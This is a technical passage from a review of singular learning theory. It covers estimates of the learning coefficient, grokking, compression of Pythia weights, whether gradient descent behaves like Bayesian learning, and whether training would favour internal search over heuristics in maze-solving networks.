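Two different polynomials can't agree throughout any interval, however short. Lakkapragada suggests that they can agree on a short one, which would make the model singular, but a better explanation is that high powers have too little effect on the loss for the sampler to measure. For inputs spread evenly between −½ and ½, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so that coefficient is effectively free at any practical temperature. Also, 500 examples can't constrain a thousand coefficients, so the coefficients can change in many directions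 without changing the training loss, even though those changes affect the population loss.

### Networks with unknown coefficients

For nonlinear networks of a realistic size, researchers can only check whether the estimates behave sensibly. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size, and the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next), all of which affect the solution that gradient descent finds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum tend to produce networks that do better on new images even when nothing in the loss rewards this, an effect known as implicit regularization.

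The experiments varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 images and momentum from 0 to 0.9, with five networks trained for each setting. Most of the networks reached a training loss of about zero, so the loss couldn't distinguish them, but the estimated λ could. Stronger implicit regularization consistently went with a lower estimate and higher accuracy on the test images. An explicit penalty on large weights had the same effect.

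The pattern is what we would expect if λ measures a useful kind of simplicity, but the sampler explored only a very small region. In the learning-rate experiments, each run had 3,000 steps with a noise variance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so noise alone would move a weight by only about 0.024 over a whole run. The estimates therefore describe the loss very close to each solution, and they may partly reflect differences in the size of the weights. Lau and colleagues also used the same sampler settings for all networks in a set and removed the few runs that diverged or gave negative estimates.

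As another check, Lau and colleagues trained the digit-recognition network with ordinary gradient descent and with entropy-SGD, a method designed to find regions of low free energy. Across 80 repetitions, the solutions from entropy-SGD had lower estimated learning coefficients on average, as the theory predicts.

### Memorising and generalising

Some networks fit their training examples early but perform poorly on new ones until much later in training, when their accuracy on new examples rises sharply. This delayed improvement, called grokking, lets researchers compare two solutions that the same network reaches with nearly the same training loss. The early solution memorises the examples, while the later one computes the answer by a method that also works for new cases.

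In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks from different random starts to do addition modulo 53, where sums wrap around to 0 after 52. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs, and was trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ throughout training, using only the training examples.

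On average, the estimated λ peaked when the networks had memorised the examples but still did badly on new pairs. It then fell as accuracy on new pairs rose. The method that worked on new pairs therefore had a lower estimated λ than memorisation. The same pattern appeared for other moduli, network widths and training settings. Higher learning rates produced lower peaks and shorter delays between memorising the examples and doing well on new pairs.

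Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and a measure of total curvature. The trace rose and fell with the estimated λ until the networks had generalised. After that, the estimated λ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise, although accuracy did not change. They suggest that weight decay was simplifying the solution while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered.

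The evidence for the fall in λ comes from these measurements rather than from the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive. For this network, their formula for memorising solutions gives a λ of at most 27,136, and their general formula for the later solution gives 80,896. The two values aren't comparable, because the first formula holds the incoming weights fixed and counts only the outgoing ones, so the lower value doesn't show that memorisation is the more degenerate solution. The second value also can't be exact for the training loss, because about 1,124 training examples with 53 outputs each can produce at most about 59,600 positive eigenvalues, while the formula's value would require 161,792. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a reference value that real solutions may fall below.

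The final estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, as the second formula predicts. This fits poorly with the idea that large networks contain a small solution and many unused parameters. If a network with twice as many units had learned the same method and left the extra units free, its λ would have been the same. Instead, the wider networks seem to have spread the method over all their units, although networks of every width generalised.

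The temperature in these experiments was also higher than usual. Cullen and colleagues multiplied the average rise in loss by 30 instead of n/log n, which would be about 160 here. For the same λ, the average rise in loss above the minimum was therefore about five times as large. They kept these settings fixed across all runs and treated only the relative sizes of the estimates as meaningful.

Lakkapragada studied the same addition task to test whether changes in free energy predict how long grokking takes. He trained 500 networks, of which 168 grokked, and estimated λ before and after grokking. The drop in free energy explained little of the variation in how long grokking took. He then repeated the test on 60 tiny networks that learn to store several features in a few dimensions. There, even the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the moments of change, and he judged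 the result inconclusive. These results are compatible with those of Cullen and colleagues, since one solution can have a lower λ than another without λ determining when training moves between them.

A memorising solution can also have a lower λ than a generalising one when the two come from different kinds of network. Lakkapragada mentions an unpublished comparison, on data from a sine curve, between a wide ReLU network that memorised the data and a model that combined a fixed set of waves and generalised. The ReLU network had the lower estimated λ. A wide network can have so much freedom of its own that comparing its λ with that of a different architecture gives little evidence about which solution is simpler.

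### Two rules with equal loss

The parenthesis experiment avoids this problem because its networks have the same design whether they check the nesting or count the parentheses, and either rule can achieve a loss of zero.

To choose which strings to add, Wang and Murfet took 30 trained networks, ranging from those that counted to those that checked the nesting, and estimated how giving each training string more weight would change λ at each solution. They used the strings whose effect on λ differed most between the two rules to guide which kinds to add. They then estimated λ for 15 of the original networks on the original data and on both modified datasets, so that only the data changed. They also trained 100 new networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten random starts and ten orderings of the examples.

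One of the two predictions about λ failed, but in both cases training shifted towards the rule whose estimated λ had fallen relative to the other rule's.

This design isolates λ better than the grokking experiments do, because researchers know both rules and can estimate λ for each on the same data. It tests whether changes in λ predict changes in what networks learn, not whether the more common rule had the lower λ to begin with. The added strings could also have affected training in other ways, such as by changing which rule reduces the loss fastest at the start.

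### Compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the estimates against an easier measurement, how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded. If a solution is highly degenerate, storing its parameters less precisely should do little damage. They rounded the weights of the Pythia language models to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 per token. They repeated this at many points in training, using saved copies published by the models' developers, for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

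Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Over much of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98 after excluding some checkpoints. Compressing the weight matrices by factorization gave a similar but less exact relationship.

Urdshals and colleagues also explain why λ and compression should be related. Imagine a grid in parameter space whose cells are just small enough to fit inside the low-loss region. Each cell has a volume of h^d, where h is the grid spacing and d is the number of parameters. Setting this equal to ε^λ and taking logarithms gives the number of bits needed for each parameter:

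b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

Doubling λ should therefore double the number of bits required. This argument is informal because a cell can have the right volume and still extend outside a long, thin region. They also prove a more rigorous result about sending n examples as a coded message. If the sender first transmits a suitable setting of the model, the total length exceeds the shortest possible by about λ log n, minus a term that depends on the multiplicity.

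The experiment supports a link between λ and compression but doesn't confirm the formula for b. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ can't exceed d/2, so the formula allows at most half a bit per parameter. Even a choice between two values takes a whole bit, so the terms the formula leaves out must account for most of the precision needed. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but the plotted line is for the number of values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits.

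Another, simpler reason the two measures rise together is that each line follows one model through training, and both the estimated λ and the required precision increased as the model learned more. The result is therefore a useful check on estimates for large transformers, whose true λ is unknown, but it is weaker evidence that λ can rank two finished solutions with the same loss. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to the sampler's settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

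### Measuring the volume itself

The method in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* estimates the volume itself, rather than how fast it shrinks, in four steps:

1. Pick a random direction from the trained parameters.
2. Find how far one can move in that direction before the network's outputs change by more than a chosen amount, usually a KL divergence of 0.01.
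3. Raise this distance to the power N, where N is the number of parameters.
4. Average the results over many directions and multiply by a known constant.

The third step is difficult because a few rare, very flat directions make up almost all of the volume, and a random sample will nearly always miss them. With N parameters, a direction that reaches 1% further than another counts 1.01^N times as much, which is a factor of about 10^4,321 for a million parameters. The simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version samples flat directions more often and corrects for this oversampling. It finds them using a record of past slopes that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps.

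Some directions are completely free and would make the volume infinite, so the method weights each parameter setting by its probability under the distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn. The result is the chance that weights drawn at random from this distribution would produce the trained network's behaviour. For the smallest Pythia model tested, with 31 million parameters, the estimated chance is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or almost 12 powers of ten per parameter. Part of this improbability may reflect how far the weights have moved from their usual starting range, rather than how precise they need to be.

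The most relevant experiment compares two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. One was trained normally on CIFAR-10. The other, the "poisoned" network, was also rewarded for misclassifying a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images well, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller estimated volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, because the extra objective slowed its learning. It became the smaller after about 30,000 steps, around when the network's performance on new images began to suffer.

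As in the grokking results, the solution that generalised better was more degenerate. But as the allowed change in outputs shrank, the estimated volume fell as if λ were N/2, the value for a network with no degeneracy. Estimates of λ for trained networks are usually far lower. The paper suggests that the KL divergence or the weighting by starting weights may explain this discrepancy.

The sampling could also produce this result. A random direction in millions of dimensions nearly always has some component along which the outputs change quadratically. The distance to the boundary is then proportional to √ε, and its Nth power to ε^(N/2), whatever the true λ is. A lower exponent could appear only in the rare flat directions. If the sample misses them, the volume estimate is too low, and the error may differ between solutions. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how close its estimates are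 to the true volumes.

Its suggested remedy is to combine the two approaches by running the sampler of Lau and colleagues at a series of temperatures and adding up the results to obtain the volume, a technique known as thermodynamic integration. This resembles adding up λ(ε) over every halving of the tolerance. It would be much slower, but researchers could use it to check the accuracy of the quicker volume estimates.

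### Networks that search

No published work appears to compare λ between a network known to search and one known to rely on heuristics for the same task. The closest work on agents is by Elliott, Murfet and colleagues, who adapted the estimator to reinforcement learning by measuring the rise in regret instead of loss. In their grid world, policies with less regret had higher estimates. But none of the policies had to plan, and their regrets differed, so the experiment doesn't show how a search and a collection of heuristics would compare at equal performance.

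The other experiments support different parts of the analogy. Memorising sums is like storing separate answers, and the general method had a lower estimated learning coefficient than memorisation. Counting parentheses is like using a shortcut, and which rule the networks learned depended on the data. A collection of heuristics falls between these cases because each rule is specialised but still covers many situations.

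A direct test could compare a network in which researchers have already found planning, such as the Sokoban network, with a second network that has the same architecture and the same score on the same puzzles but lacks the planning procedure. Training on a less varied set of puzzles might produce the second network. Researchers could then estimate λ for both networks on puzzles that both solve equally well. Repeating the estimates at several temperatures would show whether the ranking depends on the tolerance.

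## Whether low-loss volume predicts what gradient descent finds

Even if a direct test found that a search has a lower λ than a collection of heuristics, training would favour the search only if it tends to reach solutions with more low-loss volume. That is the fourth premise of the volume argument, and counting free parameters depends on it as much as λ does. Defences of the premise often run together three claims:

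- A Bayesian learner prefers solutions with a low λ.
- Gradient descent ends up roughly where a Bayesian learner would.
- A solution with a low λ computes a simple function, which works well on new inputs.

The volume argument depends only on the claims about the Bayesian learner and gradient descent. But Wentworth also used volume to explain why large networks generalise, and that explanation works only if solutions with low λ tend to be simple.

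### How far the Bayesian result reaches

Watanabe's free-energy formula shows that, given enough data, the Bayesian posterior favours regions with a low λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with realistic amounts of data the formula's errors can be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. With a million examples, a λ lower by 100 multiplies a region's posterior weight by about 10⁶⁰⁰. But if the constants the formula leaves out favoured another region by only 1% per parameter, they would multiply that region's weight by about 10^4,321 in a network with a million parameters.

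The formula also requires an analytic loss, which a ReLU network doesn't have. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) uses the loss min(|x|, |y|) to show why this could matter. Both this loss and x²y² are zero along two lines that cross at the origin. Suppose both parameters lie between −1 and 1, and take a square reaching 0.1 from the origin in each direction. For x²y², the square contains 18% of the low-loss area at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and 55% at 10⁻⁸, and its share approaches 100% as the tolerance shrinks. For min(|x|, |y|), it contains about 10% at every small tolerance, so the low-loss area doesn't concentrate near the crossing.

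Skalse doesn't consider this fatal, because smooth functions can approximate ReLU. But the approximation may differ from ReLU only at very small tolerances, which are the ones that determine λ.

### How degeneracy acts on gradient descent

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is zero in any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged, and close to zero in any direction that barely changes them. So once gradient descent enters a degenerate region, the gradient does little to move it out. A Bayesian learner doesn't use slopes and favours the same region because of its volume.

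The effect can be strong in a network that multiplies its input by a product of weights. Suppose the correct output equals the input, the loss is (product − 1)², and every weight starts at 0.01. With a step size of 0.01, a single weight takes about 34 steps to reach 0.5. Two weights take about 200 steps and three take about 4,900, because the loss is much flatter near zero with more weights in the product.

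However, the degenerate point in this example is a saddle, not a solution, so the loss can still fall in some directions. The example shows that degeneracy delays training, but not that it determines where training ends. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent without noise stays at whichever minimum it reaches, however high its λ. Something such as the noise from small batches has to move the parameters between minima for λ to affect which one training ends at.

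Step size can also rule out minima that are too steep. If the curvature in some direction is h and the step size is η, each step multiplies a small displacement in that direction by 1 − ηh, so the displacement grows when h is above 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. In the abx network, gradient descent can therefore settle at (1, 1), where the curvature is 4, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 200. Both points have the same λ and represent the same function.

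Some solutions may also be hard for gradient descent to reach, whatever their volume. Levine describes a theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz about two-layer networks learning a function of only a few of their inputs. Training proceeds in stages, and how long each stage takes to begin depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

If something similar holds for mazes, training could favour heuristics. A network can learn heuristics one at a time, and each lowers the loss a little. In a search, labelling squares by their distance from the exit is of little use until the network can also read the labels and step towards a lower one. Training could then reach a collection of heuristics first and stay there, even if the search had far more low-loss volume.

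### Corrections for where training can go

Skalse thinks gradient descent is empirically close to Bayesian sampling, and he took part in experiments in 2020 that found a close match. Murfet, replying to him, thinks the gap is larger. Levine notes that Khan and Rue derived gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. But two methods derived from the same rule can still find different solutions if one of the approximations is crude.

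Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to work out the difference. They treat the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss settings of the weights. λ measures how much pore space there is, and a second number, the spectral dimension dₛ, measures how quickly training spreads through it. After t steps, the distance the weights have moved should be proportional to t^(dₛ/2λ). For an ordinary random walk, the exponent is ½.

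In this model, training stays longer in regions with a lower λ. With a tolerance of 0.01, it stays about 100 times as long in a region whose λ is lower by 1, if nothing else differs.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker measured the exponent in six language and image models. It was 0.49 for a language model with 33 million parameters and about 0.004 for the image classifier ResNet18. Training for 100 times as long would therefore move the language model's weights about 9.5 times as far, but would move ResNet18's weights only about 2% further.

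In all six models, dₛ was no greater than λ, as the theory predicts. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated dₛ from λ and the measured exponent, so this result shows only that the weights spread no faster than a random walk, not that λ slowed them.

Their main result is that the probability that training settles on a particular set of weights falls exponentially as the loss rises, as in a Bayesian posterior, but at a different rate that depends on λ and dₛ. They interpret the difference as a correction for the fact that training can't reach some of the weights to which the posterior assigns probability.

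To test this, they trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and clustered the solutions. Training favoured solutions with lower estimated λ. It also favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did, but the correction removed almost all the difference, leaving a KL divergence of 0.009.

This is encouraging evidence for tiny networks, but the correction has an adjustable length scale, which the researchers chose by comparing predicted and observed solutions. They also approximated the posterior with a sampler that adds noise to gradient descent, so the sampler may miss some of the same regions that training misses. The theory assumes large batches and training that has settled down, and it doesn't fully cover Adam.

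A more important limitation for comparing search with heuristics is that the formula for where training settles applies only within a region where λ is roughly constant. A search and a collection of heuristics would probably lie in different regions with different values of λ. Which region training enters could depend on its early stages, which the theory leaves out.

### Opposing staircases

In their mouse-and-cheese experiments, Elliott and colleagues saw regret fall in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps, a pattern they call opposing staircases. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern as data accumulates. But these networks learned by gradient methods, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how the Bayesian theory relates to such training.

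Levine's *Math for AI Safety* lists this question as an open problem for deep linear networks, whose training Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. From suitable starting weights, training splits into independent parts, one for each pattern in the data. With two layers and a suitable unit of time, the learned strength a of a pattern follows da/dt = 2a(s − a), where s is the pattern's true strength. From a start of 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches half its true strength at time 3.5, and a pattern of strength 0.5 does so at time 6.2. The loss falls sharply as the network learns each pattern and levels off in between, near a saddle where it has learned only the strongest patterns.

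The problem is to prove or refute that a suitable version of λ rises from each saddle to the next. The ordinary λ doesn't work at a saddle because some nearby settings have a lower loss, so the volume of settings within the tolerance doesn't shrink to zero as the tolerance does. Levine suggests measuring the volume of only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below, and using the exponent of that volume instead.

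This two-sided exponent is problematic even in the abx network, where it falls along with the loss from saddle to minimum. The loss, (ab − 1)², has a saddle at a = b = 0, where it equals 1. Nearby, the loss is about 1 − 2ab, so staying within ε of 1 requires |ab| to be below about ε/2. The area of such settings is proportional to ε apart from a logarithm, so the exponent is 1. At the minimum, λ is only ½.

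Larger networks have the same difficulty. Around any saddle, the parameter settings with exactly the saddle's loss separate those with higher loss from those with lower loss, so they form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The two-sided exponent therefore can't exceed 1 at any saddle, but the estimates for the mouse networks rose from about 28 to 329. Levine proposes first running the usual λ estimator along a simulated staircase, which would show whether the estimator measures something else that does rise.

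Even a proof of the rising pattern wouldn't establish that gradient descent follows the Bayesian tradeoff. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) explains such stages without a posterior. In linear, ReLU, convolutional and other networks, training passes near saddles where a network with fewer units could compute the same function. In one example, the network pauses at a function that one unit could compute, then settles at one that two units could compute. The network moves from simple to complex functions because of the path training takes, whether or not the simpler stage has more volume.

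### Small weights as a rival explanation

Vendrov thinks trained networks generalise because weight decay selects solutions whose weights have a small sum of squares, and these needn't be the ones with the shortest description or the most volume. He cited the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which weight decay slowly favoured a general algorithm over memorisation.

When solutions have the same λ, the size of their weights can determine which one gradient descent finds. Suppose a network computes ax₁ + bx₂, the two inputs are always equal in training, and the correct output is their common value. Every solution with a + b = 1 fits perfectly and has the same curvature and a λ of ½, but these solutions give different outputs when the inputs differ. Starting from a = b = 0, gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends at a = b = ½. Adding a very weak penalty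 on large weights gives almost the same solution. For the input (1, 0), the solution a = b = ½ returns ½, while a = 1, b = 0 returns 1.

Bushnaq suspected that the two explanations might nearly coincide. He suggested that penalising large weights limits how much information one part of a network passes to another. The later parts would then compute fewer independent features, which makes the minimum broader according to McDougall and colleagues' argument. He recalled experiments in which penalising a network's connections did seem to broaden minima, but he wasn't sure that anyone had tested weight decay itself. Vendrov agreed that such an equivalence would change his mind.

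The tanh network with spare units fits Bushnaq's suggestion, because weight decay pushes those units towards the arrangement with the lowest λ. But weight decay can also remove degeneracy. Adding 0.01(a² + b²) to the loss of the abx network makes the total about 0.98 higher at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so the total is no longer constant along the curve ab = 1. For the loss and penalty together, λ at the minimum is 1 instead of ½. If training includes weight decay, an estimate of λ that leaves it out is for a different function from the one being minimised.

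### Low λ and simple functions

Skalse's main objection concerns the link between λ and simplicity. His example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and an output of 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. The constant function needs a product of five parameters to equal 1, whereas x⁴ needs only θ₁ = 1 and leaves that product at zero, where the parameters have more freedom. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest λ, so a Bayesian learner would generalise badly by preferring it to the constant function, which seems the most natural guess.

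The conclusion about volume is right, but because of the multiplicity rather than λ. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish the five functions, each of the polynomial's five coefficients adds ½ to λ whichever function is correct, so λ is always 5/2. The multiplicity at the most degenerate settings is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function, so the low-loss volume of x⁴ is larger by a factor that grows as the fourth power of log(1/ε). The model of Lau and colleagues that moves between a simple function and a random lookup table illustrates the same point with λ itself.

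Skalse concludes that it is a mistake to call a function "low λ", because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another. Predicting how a network generalises requires knowing which functions its architecture gives the most volume, which the general theory does not determine.

These results are consistent with Watanabe's theorems. When the model can represent the true distribution, a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior has an expected error of about λ/n after n examples, for large n. A learner using the polynomial model meets the theory's assumptions, and its expected error after 100 examples is about 0.025, whether the correct function is 1 or x⁴. Skalse objects that many other theories already guarantee good predictions with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why neural networks predict well with little data.

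Murfet accepted that one can build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ. In his view, λ measures how much information it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already nearly correct, while Kolmogorov complexity measures how much it takes to specify a program from scratch. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but he agreed that it doesn't answer the separate question of why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Skalse replied that his criticism was exactly that the theory leaves this second question unanswered.

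Other commenters objected that the polynomial is a pathological case, and Skalse agreed. He thinks low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and some replies suggest why. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function. If two neighbouring pieces have the same slope, the joint between them can move without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends leaves the parameters more freedom. In the polynomial model, by contrast, most of the freedom comes from rescaling, which is possible almost everywhere.

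Skalse prefers a more direct explanation. He argues that neural network architectures give exponentially more volume to functions with short descriptions, and that training resembles sampling from the parameter settings that fit the data. He thinks that if both claims are true, the explanation does not need λ.

A reply to Skalse points out a gap in the usual argument for a bias towards simple functions. If an architecture is itself simple to describe, a complex function can't take up much volume, because a large volume would give it a short description. But this doesn't guarantee that every simple function takes up a lot of volume. Polynomials obey the same limit and often generalise badly. Vendrov's objection to compact search, restated in terms of volume, is that a function that needs a loop may have a very short program and still take up little volume in a network without loops.

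### Bushnaq's bound for unfamiliar inputs

The λ/n result assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it can't tell whether a maze network will cope when someone moves the exit. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound without this assumption. It concerns a Bayesian learner that predicts a series of yes-or-no labels and sees the correct label after each prediction. The bound compares the learner with any fixed parameter setting, called the reference here, and the proof has four steps:

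1. The learner's total loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole series of labels. This probability is an average over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior.
2. Keep only the settings whose log-probabilities are within ε bits of the reference's on every possible input. Dropping the others can only reduce the average.
3. Over n examples, each remaining setting loses at most nε bits more than the reference.
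4. If these settings make up a fraction V of the prior, restricting the average to them costs at most log₂(1/V) bits.

The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the reference's by at most nε + log₂(1/V) bits. If V is 2^(−1000) for a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than the reference over a million examples, or 0.002 bits per example on average, wherever the inputs come from.

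The volume in this bound includes only parameter settings that agree with the reference on every input the learner might meet, whereas the volume that defines λ requires agreement only on average over the training data. A parameter that matters only in unfamiliar mazes is therefore free under the training loss but not under this bound. Bushnaq leaves open whether the bound's volume also shrinks as a power of ε, and whether the sampling method for λ could estimate the exponent.

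The bound resembles an older result about programs. Suppose a computer runs random strings of 10,000 bits as programs. If a program uses only its first 1,000 bits, the other 9,000 can take any value, so at least one string in 2^1000 behaves the same way. A Bayesian learner that starts with all such strings equally likely has a total log loss at most about 1,000 bits higher than the program's. Under the volume argument, unused parameters likewise increase the share of a network's parameter settings that behave the same way.

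Bushnaq wants to show that the number of bits a network needs to implement a program is about the program's length plus a fixed overhead. He hasn't proved this, and he expects it to fail for some architectures. Even in a transformer that writes out its reasoning, which can run programs of this kind, the parameters of spare units aren't completely free. A large negative bias can switch a ReLU unit off, but its other weights must then stay small enough not to switch it back on. In his attempts, this constraint raised the number of bits the network needed per bit of program, so the free parameters saved fewer bits than the argument requires.

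The bound gives search the greatest advantage when heuristics fail on unfamiliar mazes. When the bound compares a Bayesian learner with the search, the learner can't keep making high-loss mistakes that the search would avoid, however often the exit moves. But the learner has to keep updating after each move, and all of the allowed excess loss could occur on the first unfamiliar mazes. The bound doesn't apply to a network whose weights no longer change, or to gradient descent.

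If the heuristics work in every maze the learner meets, they can serve as the reference too, and the bound doesn't determine which solution the learner will favour. Even a proof of Bushnaq's conjecture wouldn't settle this. If the search needs 1,000 bits and the heuristics 1,100, the conjecture would guarantee the search a larger minimum volume but set no maximum on the heuristics' volume. The heuristics could still have more volume than the search if their parameters can change more without raising the loss much.
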